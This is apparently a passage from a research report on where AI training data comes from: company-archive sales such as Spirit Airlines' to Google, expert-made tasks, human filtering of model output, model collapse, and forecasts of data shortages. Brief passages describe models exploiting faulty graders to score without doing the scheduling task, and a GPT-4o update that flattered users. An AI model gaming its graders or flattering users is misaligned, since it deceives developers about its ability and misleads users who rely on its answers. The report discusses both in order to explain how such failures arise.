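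In October about 120 members of Congress asked both companies, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Hoyle (2026), to exclude at least training records, timecards, payroll data and any Microsoft 365 content containing information about flight attendants. Excluding the Microsoft 365 content could have removed a large part of the emails and chats that made the archive worth buying.

The parties settled for less. A privacy ombudsman had recommended approving the sale without passengers' personal information, and in November Google agreed to further protections for staff (Shepardson, 2026, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*). The sale excludes health and medical data, alcohol and drug tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Under the new terms,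 the contractor must assess the risk that someone could identify passengers or employees from the processed records. An independent reviewer, chosen in consultation with the union, must examine that assessment before the contractor can certify the data for release to Google.

Judge Lane approved the sale on 17 November, about three months after the auction. The settlement deals with the union's main complaint, but it can't resolve the conflict between protecting privacy and keeping the links that make the data useful. The August agreement also let Google pass the data to other companies that accept the same limits, and PPC Land found no cap on the number of transfers. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a consumer privacy company, told Smalley that every time someone copies, licenses or steals a dataset like this, someone finds a way to connect the pieces.

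European law would have made the sale harder. According to The Next Web, records with codes in place of names still count as personal data in Europe if the recipient could realistically identify someone. A company would also need a separate legal basis to reuse records it had collected to run flights and pay staff. The Spirit sale is therefore weak evidence that European companies' records will become available.

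### Other companies' records

The Spirit sale is the largest known of its kind, but smaller ones came first. SimpleClosure, which helps failed startups shut down, also helps them sell their old code, chats and emails to AI companies, ITPro reports. Micro1 has also bought datasets from failed startups, usually for up to $2 million each.

That $2 million ceiling is much higher than Spirit's price would suggest. A startup with 100 email accounts would have about 46 million tokens at Spirit's average per account, worth about $12,500 at Google's price per token. If the startup received $2 million, the buyer would be paying more than $43,000 per million tokens, slightly above the rate for HarperCollins books. Perhaps few startups get close to $2 million, or perhaps buyers pay mainly for the code and the record of how programmers developed it. Either way, multiplying Spirit's price per token by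 the size of another archive won't give a reliable valuation.

Failed companies are the easiest sellers. They have no competitors to fear and no customers or staff to keep, and their creditors want cash. Buyers can get more of them to sell by raising the price, but that won't make more companies fail, so once most closing companies offer their records, higher prices will no longer increase this supply.

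Larger growth would have to come from companies still in business. Mercor says it already helps leading companies license their operational data to AI developers, and that the Spirit bid applied the same process to a bankruptcy. Google has reportedly tried to buy code from developers who sell apps in its Play Store. Neither ITPro's report nor Mercor's statement gives volumes or prices, so it is hard to tell how many companies have accepted such offers.

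A company that is still operating would probably want far more than Spirit got. For an airline with billions of dollars in revenue, $10 million would hardly justify the risk of a leak, a dispute with a union or a competitor learning how it sets fares. Developers could offer benefits such as cheaper AI services instead of cash. They can also record their own staff, but Meta paused a plan to do so after employees objected.

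Exclusive sales limit how much an archive relieves the industry's shortage. Under the August agreement, Spirit can't sell the same records to another developer, so Google's rivals gain nothing unless Google passes them on. One commenter quoted by PPC Land thought Mercor should have bid more than $10 million and resold the data to three to five developers. If he is right about demand, brokers will probably win more of these auctions, and each archive will reach more models.

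### What experts produce

Company records show what people did, but rarely whether it was right. Spirit's emails contain good and bad decisions, with no labels to distinguish them. Developers pay experts partly to supply this judgement, in three main forms.

- **Demonstrations** are worked examples that a model learns to imitate, such as an accountant's recorded steps in reconciling two ledgers.
- **Grading criteria** list what a good answer must contain. For a contract review, a lawyer might give three points for finding a cap on liability and take away five for inventing a clause. A second model can then apply the list to thousands of answers.
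- **Reinforcement-learning environments** combine a simulated workplace with tasks that a program or another model grades.

An environment takes the most work. For the storm example, a team might build a task like this:

1. A former crew scheduler describes a realistic problem: twelve cancelled flights, a list of available crews and legal limits on working hours.
2. Engineers build a copy of the scheduling software and fill it with invented flights, employees and messages.
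3. The expert solves the problem in the simulation, to prove that it has a solution.
4. The team writes a grader that checks the final schedule. Every flight needs a crew, and nobody may exceed the legal hours.
5. Engineers run current models on the task many times. They read the attempts to see whether models find tricks that satisfy the grader without doing the job.

The last step also sets the difficulty. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight attempts and a chance p of passing each time, the probability that this happens is p^8 + (1 − p)^8.

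| Chance of passing one attempt | Chance that all eight have the same result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

A task is most useful for training when the model passes it about half the time, and it loses nearly all its value once the model has mastered it. Good text keeps most of its value for the next model, but developers have to keep replacing mastered tasks with harder ones. Spending on environments could therefore rise every year without increasing the stock of useful tasks, so growing revenue doesn't prove that the supply is growing.

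### What a task costs

Suppose an expert takes ten hours to write a task, solve it and draft the grading criteria, and a second expert takes five hours to check it. At $100 an hour, this comes to $1,500. If a third of tasks fail the checks, each accepted task costs $2,250. A vendor that pays two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, as Mercor does, would charge $3,375. If the experts were lawyers paid $400 an hour, the top rate mentioned earlier, the price would be $13,500. Building the simulated software costs extra, but the team can spread that cost over many tasks.

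If the expert's instructions, solution and criteria come to 5,000 tokens, the cheaper task costs $675,000 per million tokens. That is about what the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost to produce per token, and 2,500 times the central price of Spirit's records. No developer would pay that much just to get more text. But the model also generates text as it practises the task. If it makes 64 attempts of 20,000 tokens each, one task yields 1.3 million tokens of graded work, at about $2,600 per million before the cost of computation.

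These sums are illustrative, and they depend most on how many hours the work takes. A short question with a known answer might take an expert thirty minutes, while a simulated week of work at a law firm could take a team several days.

Mercor reportedly took in $614 million during the first half of 2026 and paid about $410 million of it to contractors, enough for 4.1 million hours at $100 an hour. If the contractors had spent all those hours typing, they would have produced about 12 billion tokens. That is a third of the central estimate for Spirit's archive, for 61 times the money.

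A half-year revenue total and an annualised figure for the latest month can give quite different impressions of a fast-growing data vendor. Adding Mercor's revenue to its contractors' earnings would count most of the money twice.

### How purchased data goes wrong

**Faulty tasks** can do more damage than bad text. A false sentence on a web page is a tiny part of the trillions of tokens in a training set, but a faulty grader rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it. If the grader for the storm task didn't check working hours, a model could assign one pilot to all twelve flights and get full marks, and training would reinforce the habit. A grader can also reject correct answers, and a broken task that no model ever passes may be mistaken for a very hard one. Having an expert solve each task in the simulation catches some of these errors.

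**Model-written submissions** are tempting to contractors who earn a fixed fee per task, because a chatbot can draft a plausible solution in a minute. A buyer who accepts one pays an expert's rate for synthetic data it could have made itself. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but gives contractors a reason to work slowly. Recording the expert's screen makes cheating harder and captures the steps as well as the answer. Banning AI completely may soon make the examples out of date, because many professionals now use it in their jobs.

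Company archives can also contain text written by chatbots. Spirit's emails run from 2018 to 2026, so more than three years of them date from after ChatGPT's release, and a buyer can't easily tell which ones a chatbot drafted.

**Leaks** cause different harms depending on the kind of data. If someone steals company records, the people in them lose their privacy. If a set of tasks leaks with its answers, later models may memorise the answers, and the tasks would no longer measure the models' ability. The buyer of an exclusive set would also lose the advantage it had paid for.

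**Consent** is easier to get for commissioned work, because experts know they are making training data and can agree to terms before they start. But they may still break a promise to someone else. A banker who rebuilds a former employer's financial model from memory could be revealing confidential methods, and a vendor would have trouble noticing. Spirit's staff couldn't agree to terms in advance, since many wrote their emails years before anyone proposed to train a model on them. They got stronger protections largely because they had unions that could object, and most American workers have no union.

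### Nobody has published the decisive test

Company records plausibly improve language models, but no developer has published an experiment showing by how much. Google paid $10 million for records before anyone outside the company could have measured the benefit. Its winning bid reflects the benefit it expected, which bidders in a new market can easily misjudge.

A useful test would be to train one copy of a model on a company's linked records and another on the same number of tokens of ordinary business text, then compare them on office tasks at a different company. Tasks from the same company would mostly test whether the model had memorised the company's procedures. A third copy could be trained on the same records with the links between systems broken to protect privacy, which would show how much that protection reduces performance.

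The developer should also compare the records with what else the money could buy. $10 million would pay for about 3,000 expert-made tasks at $3,375 each. Spirit's archive has far more material, but the tasks come with solutions and marks. The two may work best together, because an archive contains thousands of real problems that experts could turn into tasks. Much of the records' value would then depend on how many experts the developer could hire to work through them.

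## Filtering model output with human judgement at scale

Expert-made data is expensive because someone pays for every hour of the work. But hundreds of millions of people already read model output every day and decide for free what to keep, correct or throw away. If developers could collect those decisions and train on the output people accepted, ordinary chatbot use would become a source of human-filtered synthetic data, which is training text that a model writes and people select.

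### How much models write

Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* recounts a February 2024 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's output at 100 billion words a day and that of everyone on Earth at about 100 trillion. At that rate, OpenAI's models produce 36.5 trillion words a year. If one per cent of those words carried a usable human judgement, that would be 365 billion words, or about 460 billion tokens, which is half a per cent of the distinct, usable text on the web.

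The number of tokens Google processes each month rose from 9.7 trillion in May 2024 to 480 trillion a year later and over 3,200 trillion in May 2026, according to *I/O 2026*, a speech by its chief executive (Pichai, 2026). These totals very likely include the text that goes into the models as well as the text that comes out. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes eight tokens in for every token out, which gives Google about 130 million output tokens a second, or 11 trillion a day. *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) quotes a December 2025 interview that put one AI company's output at around 10 trillion tokens a day, so the estimate for Google is at least plausible.

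Epoch AI also cites an estimate that all providers combined process 5 billion tokens a second, a rate growing about tenfold a year. At the same eight-to-one ratio, their models would generate 17,500 trillion tokens a year. One per cent of that would exceed all the usable text on the web.

The one per cent is a guess, however, and probably much too high, because much of the output is search summaries that people glance at or intermediate work by software agents that nobody reads. The table starts from Google's estimated output and applies a series of shares. These are also guesses, but they show which quantities a forecaster would need to find out.

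| Step | Share that remains | Trillions of tokens a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output | | 4,100 |
| A person reads it properly | 10% | 410 |
| The developer can tell what the person thought of it | 5% | 20 |
| The person thought it was good | 50% | 10 |
| The developer may train on it | 50% | 5 |
| It doesn't closely repeat other output | 20% | 1 |

One trillion tokens is about the assumed size of Reddit's archive and a fortieth of what the one per cent rule would give. Tenfold growth would make up most of that difference in eighteen months, but only if people still read and judge the same share of the output. Agents working on their own probably account for a growing part of that output.

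### What a choice adds

A model can learn from its own writing when people filter it, because their choices add new information. Each choice can convey only a limited amount.

Suppose a model writes n answers to a question and a person picks the best. An answer can win only if it is among the n, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single attempt. Training on the winners can therefore make any answer at most n times as likely as before. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives this bound. Each bit of information corresponds to a factor of two, so the person's choice conveys at most log2 n bits.

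For comparison, at a loss of 2.0 nats per token, each token of human text carries about 2.9 bits that the model failed to predict (2.0 / ln 2).

| Human contribution | Information, in bits |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, when 90 per cent are up | 0.5 on average |
| Choosing one of 4 answers | at most 2 |
| Choosing one of 50 answers | at most 5.6 |
| Replacing 10 tokens of an answer | about 29 |
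| Writing a 500-token answer | about 1,440 |

By this measure, a person who writes an answer provides 720 times as much information as one who picks from four answers. This understates the value of picking, because most of the bits in a written answer reflect incidental wording, whereas a pick reflects quality. The effect of picking also compounds over repeated rounds. Five rounds of picking from four answers and retraining could make a good answer up to 1,024 times as likely, so an answer that a model gives once in a thousand tries could become its usual answer.

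In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how much selecting the best of a model's answers could improve its output. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a five-by-five matrix, which are five numbers that summarise it. When the model listed 50 candidate answers, at least one was correct to within 1 per cent for 60.4 per cent of matrices. The candidate that the model rated most probable was correct for only 19.2 per cent. A good filter can improve the output by picking out correct answers that the model ranks below wrong ones.

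Like rewriting, selection can't supply facts that the model never learned. Users' messages often add more new information than their judgements of the output do, because people paste in documents, describe problems and explain what went wrong. Villalobos and colleagues list training on users' messages among the ways a model might learn from the real world.

### Where the judgements come from

Ratings are the easiest judgements to interpret, but few people give them, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A developer can also show people two answers and ask which is better, so that it doesn't matter if some raters are more generous than others.

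**Edits** show where an answer failed and what it should have said. They are ambiguous when users change a correct answer to suit their own purposes, and the developer never sees edits that users make after copying the text into another program.

**Accepted code** is a stronger signal because the programmer has to keep working with the result. Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke and may mean little, but code that is still in the product a month later has usually passed tests and a colleague's review. Google has a large internal supply of this kind of data. Pichai said its internal developer tools were processing over 3 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, up from half a trillion in March, and that this had created a feedback loop that helped improve Gemini 3.5. He didn't say which signals the company used. At the May rate, and with 25 tokens in for each token out, a ratio Epoch AI uses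 for programming, the tools would generate about 42 trillion tokens a year. Skilled staff would judge this output, and Google would have few problems getting permission to use it.

Outsiders can tell which model outputs people preferred only from what users publish. Ferbach and colleagues describe how the image generator Midjourney offered four pictures for each request. Users asked for a larger version of the one they liked, and the public dataset JourneyDB collected those enlarged pictures. Published text is a weaker signal, because a web page rarely shows that a model wrote it or how many drafts the author rejected, and spammers publish everything. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the known remedies for bad synthetic data assume that a developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels for it. A developer that crawls the open web may have none of these.

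### The price of paid filtering

A developer could also pay people to read model output and filter it. A person reading 240 words a minute covers text six times as fast as a typist producing 40. At the earlier wage of $15 an hour, reading costs about $833 per million tokens, compared with $5,000 for typing. The cost per million tokens kept is $833 divided by the share of text the reader keeps, so filtering is cheaper than typing if the reader keeps more than a sixth of the text.

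This break-even point moves if readers can stop early. The last column assumes they reject a bad output after reading a fifth of it.

| Share kept | Cost per million tokens kept, reading everything | Cost when readers stop early |
|---|---|---|
| All | $833 | $833 |
| 1 in 2 | $1,667 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 6 | $5,000 | $1,667 |
| 1 in 26 | $21,667 | $5,000 |

Paying people to filter general prose costs less than paying them to type it, but is almost as uneconomical. In the earlier example of a billion-dollar training run, a million tokens of ordinary text was worth $33. Even if every output passed, paying the reader alone would cost 25 times that. Large volumes of filtered text therefore depend on users who read model output for their own reasons.

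The cost of generating the text is smaller, though not always negligible. Epoch AI reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day, and calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the open model Kimi K2.6. That works out to $60 or $12 per million output tokens, including the input. The $60 is more than ordinary text was worth in the example, although a developer running its own model would pay less than retail.

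Typing speed hardly matters for specialist work. Filtering saves time when the share of outputs kept exceeds the ratio of checking time to writing time. An expert who writes 500 words an hour but reads at full speed could reject 27 of every 28 outputs and still save time. But checking is often much slower than reading. In the earlier costing of expert-made tasks, writing a task took ten hours and checking it took five, so filtering model-written tasks would save time only if more than half of them passed.

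### Model collapse

Training on unfiltered model output can make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on encyclopaedia text, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared early, and the later models produced increasingly repetitive and unrealistic text, a decline known as model collapse.

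Sampling alone can remove rare facts when models are trained on other models' output. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 10,000, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or 37 per cent. If the fact is missing, the next model, trained on those documents, cannot learn it. If it survives, it faces a similar risk in the next generation, and the chance that it has disappeared after ten generations is about 84 per cent. Common facts last much longer, so the average quality of the text can look fine while its variety shrinks. Real models also make errors, which add to this loss.

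The experiment discards the human text after the first round, which a sensible developer would not do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead trained each model on the original data plus everything that earlier models had generated, and collapse no longer occurred. In the simple statistical model they analysed, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, whereas accumulating it keeps the error below about 1.64 times that of the first generation, however many generations follow.

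Even if the damage is limited, synthetic text may not help. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model improving as its dataset grows. The two findings are compatible. Keeping the human text stops errors from compounding, but a fixed share of flawed text can still leave some error that more data won't remove.

The 0.1 per cent figure is a poor guide to actual training sets. Microsoft and Arcee AI trained usable models on sets in which machine-written text made up as much as 40 to 55 per cent, and Roberts and colleagues got their best average result with 32 per cent. The developers selected this text, and much of it was rewritten from human documents, whereas the theory concerns output with errors that nobody has removed.

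### How good a filter has to be

Feng and colleagues worked out when an imperfect filter is good enough. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share p of them wrong. A filter keeps each right answer with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. The surviving answers are then (1 − p)φ right to pψ wrong. With unlimited data, a simple model trained on the survivors learns whichever kind is in the majority, so it succeeds when

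p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

The right-hand side is the highest error rate the filter can tolerate. The three human filters below use invented probabilities to show how this limit varies.

| Filter | Keeps right answers (φ) | Keeps wrong answers (ψ) | Highest error rate it can cope with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Casual user | 90% | 45% | 67% |
| Careful expert | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| User who prefers flattering mistakes | 60% | 80% | 43% |
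| Perfect checker | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A casual user who approves nearly half of all wrong answers is still a useful filter. The filter's usefulness depends on how much more often the user approves right answers than wrong ones.

The eigenvalue experiment supports the idea, though the threshold was lower than the theory predicts. Feng and colleagues had the original model label new matrices and trained new models on the results. With 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times the original training set, the new model did worse than the original. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the original once the filter's score on the formula above reached about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping every right answer and 54 per cent of the wrong ones. The original model was wrong about 80 per cent of the time, so the theory would have required a score of 0.80. Perhaps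 wrong eigenvalues do less harm because they vary, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

In their other experiment, on language, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on an eighth of a set of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries that a filter ranked highest gave a better model than training on all 307,000 professional ones. The comparison favours the method, because the filter and the final test both scored summaries by how many words they shared with the professional versions. The filter also required a professional summary of every article, and a developer that had those would have little need for synthetic ones.

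Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but filtering Llama-2's summaries with it worked about as well as choosing at random. Keeping the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability worked better, and the model trained on them beat the original. Feng and colleagues attribute part of that gain to the articles being summarised, most of which the original model hadn't trained on. Chatbot users similarly supply new material when they ask questions. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) describes training sets in which people choose the questions and a model writes the answers.

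### What repeated filtering does to variety

Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeating the cycle of writing, choosing and retraining raises the outputs' average score for human preference until the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs that the original could produce. The gain in each round depends on how much the outputs differ in score, and repeated selection eventually removes those differences.

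A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and people who see one of each prefer the first 60 per cent of the time. In each round, users pick one of two random outputs, and the next model trains on the picks. The first style's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent after one round and to 89 per cent after ten. The second style's share falls to 11 per cent, even though people who see both still choose it 40 per cent of the time. If two-thirds of every training set is original text, the first style settles at about 52 per cent.

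Ferbach and colleagues tested this with a model that generates small pictures in ten categories. In each of ten rounds, the model made 50,000 pictures and a simulated judge kept 2,500. When the judge preferred aeroplanes, the model ended up generating only aeroplanes. Even a judge that preferred any clearly recognisable picture, whatever its category, made the mix steadily more uneven, because some categories are easier to recognise. When two-thirds of the training data were real pictures, the categories stayed roughly balanced and the average score still rose. The theory guarantees that a model stays close to the original data if the filtered share is less than one divided by the number of options users choose from, or a quarter for four options. Larger shares may also be safe, but the proof doesn't cover them.

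The same paper connects filtering with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots on ratings. In that method, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the chatbot is trained to score well on those predictions without moving too far from its starting point. Repeated filtering leads to the same result when people choose from a very large number of options, and each further round weakens the limit on how far the model can move. Developers have therefore been using much of the information in people's choices for years. Preference training also learns from the rejected answers, and it can apply a limited number of judgements to unlimited new output. So collecting approved answers as pretraining text may add less than their volume suggests.

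Later theoretical work is mainly concerned with the filter. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated retraining with a biased filter in a simple statistical model. Filtering can help at first by removing noise, but over many rounds the retrained model converges on what the filter favours, including its errors. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and puts a limit on the loss. If the filter's distribution of good answers differs from the true one by ε, on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the true score can be up to C√(2ε) lower than the score the filter reports, where C bounds the size of the score. Halving this limit therefore requires cutting ε to a quarter.

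People's preferences may also change as they see more model output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this process, in which the model learns from preferences that its own output has influenced, and both can drift towards a narrow range. The paper proposes a way to choose the reference data so that the process stays near a desired result. It tests the method on small images and on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with news text, but neither test measures how real users' preferences change.

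### Tests, proof checkers and people

A program can filter some kinds of model output. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, and a test suite runs code and compares its output with the expected result. Villalobos and colleagues judged in 2024 that synthetic data had shown the most promise in fields where output can be checked this way, and cited AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve olympiad geometry problems using only synthetic data.

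Automatic filters have the greatest advantage over human reviewers on hard problems, where right answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A careful reviewer who keeps 90 per cent of right answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones would keep about 22 wrong answers for every right one. A proof checker would keep only the right one, and could examine all 1,000 attempts in the time a person takes to read a few.

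A checker tests only what someone has specified. Code can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain. A formal proof can be valid even if the theorem is trivial or its formal statement isn't what the mathematician meant. Someone still has to decide what is worth proving and whether the specification matches the purpose.

Only people can judge whether a joke is funny, a letter of condolence is tactful, or a summary emphasises what its reader needs, because the model is meant to produce the right reaction in the reader. Neither a checker nor a reader can tell immediately whether a business plan or a course of medical treatment is good. Its effects on sales or health appear months later, and a developer would need permission to collect that data.

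Some tasks, such as explaining a historical event, fall between these cases because sources can settle the facts but not whether the account is balanced. Developers often use another model to judge these. Yu and Xiong used automatic scores, including scores for quality and faithfulness, to train the models that rewrote their documents, and found that the rewrites did not collapse towards a narrow range. But comparing a rewrite with its source is much easier than judging an original answer, and Llama-3's failure to improve on random choice shows that a model can write well without being a reliable judge.

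### How human filters fail

**Flattery** led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, within days of releasing it. The model had begun to praise and agree with users excessively. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Early trials with users had looked good, as one would expect if users like flattery. In the table of filters, filtering by a user who prefers flattering mistakes gives worse results than no filter, and more ratings of the same kind would only make the model more reliably wrong.

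Raters who rely on models waste a developer's money, just as contractors do when they submit a chatbot's work. If the model a rater consults also wrote the answers, it is most likely to approve the errors that most need catching. Ordinary users can create the same problem when they ask an assistant to check its own work before they accept it.

**Errors beyond the rater's skill** become a bigger problem as models improve. Someone who can't follow a legal argument will approve a bad one about as often as a good one if both are fluent, so φ and ψ are nearly equal and the filter does almost nothing. A developer could count only the ratings of people with the relevant skill, but that leaves fewer ratings and brings back the cost of experts. Some errors show up in use, as when code crashes, but others, such as a wrong date in a school essay, may never be noticed.

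**Consent** requirements make the usable supply smaller than volume figures suggest. About a quarter of the tokens that Google processed in May 2026 went through its service for outside developers, at 19 billion a minute. By October the rate was nearly 32 billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion a minute on its equivalent service a year earlier. OpenAI has said since 2023 that it doesn't train on such data unless the customer agrees. Even when the customer agrees, the model's developer may never see whether people kept the output, because the customer's own product usually records that. Individual users can often refuse permission too, and those with the most sensitive or specialised work have the most reason to do so. A conversation may also include other people's emails or an employer's records, which the user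 has no right to share.

### What experiments have covered so far

Human judgement clearly works in post-training, where a few hundred thousand comparisons can change a model's behaviour a great deal. This doesn't show that model output that people have approved can replace trillions of tokens of human text in pretraining, where the model has to learn facts and skills as well as how to behave.

The direct evidence comes from much smaller or different experiments, none of which involved large numbers of real users choosing text. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on a matrix task and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise news, using known correct answers to simulate the better filters. Ferbach and colleagues used small images and had a program judge them. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites two studies in which a filtered subset beat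 the full human-written set in some settings, but one of these is Feng and colleagues' news experiment.

Developers have pretrained good models partly on large amounts of machine-written text, which they filtered and mixed with human text. Programs did most of the filtering, and the published results don't separate its effect from that of the text itself. No developer has published a pretraining run that compares a trillion tokens of user-approved output with a trillion tokens of unfiltered output, or with another pass over the human text.

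The closest thing to a trial at that scale is happening by accident. Since late 2022, people have been posting chatbot text on the web, often after choosing or correcting it, and every new crawl includes some of it. Developers that train on recent crawls are therefore already using human-filtered output, but they don't know how much of it they have, who approved it or how carefully.

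## How to forecast whether data will slow progress

The kind of data that is scarce depends on the capability, so a forecaster should start by naming the capability. Predicting general prose better mostly requires more data, harder mathematics requires better data, and a job that leaves little written record requires data that covers the work. The forecaster should then list the possible supply, compare it with demand and with the compute it would replace, and allow for training methods that need less data.

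### What each source could supply

Most of these figures are rough, and several rest on guesses made in the earlier calculations.

| Source | Possible supply | Cost | Delay | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New public web text | 5 trillion usable tokens a year | Free to copy | None | General prose, some of it machine-written |
| Repetition | 3 to 5 times the usable stock, once | Compute | None | Nothing new |
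| Rewriting | Trillions of tokens a year | Compute, plus 1 to 67% for the rewriter | Weeks | New formats, and whatever the rewriter knows |
| Licences, scanned books, PDFs | About 1.5 trillion tokens a year since 2023 | From $160 per million tokens for scans to $40,000 for licensed books | Months | Books, papers, news |
| Speech transcripts | 14 trillion tokens, once | Unpublished | Months to years | Talks, lessons, conversation |
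| Private messages and closed platforms | 2,000 trillion raw tokens, once | Not for sale | Unknown | Everyday conversation |
| Company records | 37 billion tokens from Spirit; 90 trillion if every company sold | $270 per million tokens | Three months for Spirit | Linked office work |
| Expert-made tasks | 360,000 a year from a supplier of Mercor's size | $3,375 each | Weeks to months | Unwritten skills, with grading |
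| Paid typing | 88 trillion tokens a year from 10 million people | $5,000 per million tokens | Years | Whatever the writers know |
| Model output filtered by users | 1 trillion tokens a year | Close to free | None | Which answers people prefer |

Adding up the second column would be a mistake because some rows are yearly flows and others are stocks that a developer can use only once. Repetition and rewriting also reuse the same text, and graded tasks aren't comparable to tokens.

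New web text, licensed text and user-filtered output together add about 7.5 trillion tokens a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the average growth of training datasets at a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a developer with 40 trillion tokens would need another 60 trillion within a year, and most of that would have to come from text that already exists.

### General text: what a shortage costs

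Suppose the question is how far a shortage of general text will hold back the largest training run of mid-2030. A developer with half the text it wants can still use all its compute by training a model twice as large. The scaling law shows what this costs:

1. If text is short by a factor of s, the size penalty falls by a factor of s^0.3478 and the data penalty rises by a factor of s^0.3658.
2. At the compute-optimal point, the size penalty is 51.3 per cent of the loss that training could still remove, and the data penalty is 48.7 per cent. The shortage therefore multiplies that loss by 0.513/s^0.3478 + 0.487 × s^0.3658. When s is 2, the result is 1.031.
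3. With ample text, the removable loss shrinks in proportion to compute^0.178. To match a rival that has ample text, the developer therefore needs 1.031^(1/0.178), or about 1.19, times as much compute.

The last column converts this handicap into time, assuming that compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

| Share of the wanted text available | Compute needed, relative to a rival with ample text | Time behind the rival |
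|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.2× | 2 months |
| 1/3 | 1.5× | 4 months |
| 1/5 | 2.4× | 8 months |
| 1/10 | 5.7× | 16 months |

A forecast of training compute gives the demand for data. If the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025, it will reach 3 × 10^29 in mid-2030 and need about 1,000 trillion tokens. If the effective stock grows by 5 per cent a year, it will be about 410 trillion tokens by then.

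| Assumptions | Tokens wanted | Effective tokens available | Delay by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 1,000 trillion | 410 trillion | 3 months |
| Every book, transcript and licence added | 1,000 trillion | 530 trillion | 1 month |
| Stock at the bottom of its range | 1,000 trillion | 140 trillion | 12 months |
| Compute grows only 2.5-fold a year | 400 trillion | 410 trillion | None |

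These estimated delays are probably too short, because the scaling law seems to underestimate how much worse models perform when they are very large for the amount of text they train on. Even if the true delays are twice as long, the delay in the central case is only about six months.

At the compute prices in the earlier billion-dollar example, the run of 3 × 10^29 operations would cost about $150 billion, so money may limit it before text does. A developer that could afford the run would have good reason to buy text, because without the additional text in the second row it would have to spend about 22 per cent more on compute, or $33 billion, to get the same result. Buying and scanning one copy of every book would cost about $2 billion.

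### Methods that need less data

Better training methods could close the gap without any new text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a way to measure such improvements. It fits a curve showing how a reference method's loss falls with more data at a fixed model size, then uses the curve to find how much data the reference method would need to match each new method. If the reference method would need 2 trillion tokens to match one method and 1 trillion to match another, the first is twice as data-efficient as the second.

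In the central case, the developer wants 2.4 times as much text as exists. Data efficiency would have to improve by about 25 per cent a year to close that gap in four years. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance 2.5-fold a year. If that saving is split equally between parameters and tokens, the need for text shrinks about 1.6-fold a year, which is more than enough. At the bottom of the estimate's range, the need shrinks only 1.6-fold over the whole four years, so a gap would remain.

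But some of that progress may already be counted in the estimate of supply. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that what people call algorithmic progress includes better data, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data accounts for a large part of it. An experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared GPT-2-era models and datasets with recent ones. The results suggest, on what the experimenters call a naive reading, that better data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. A forecaster who raises the usable share of the web because filters have improved, and then applies the full 2.5-fold efficiency trend, counts the same improvement twice.

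Efficiency gains also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Their experiments suggest that most of the rest came from methods that help more as compute grows. The trend could therefore weaken if growth in compute slows, and a small experiment can't establish how much compute a method will save in a large run.

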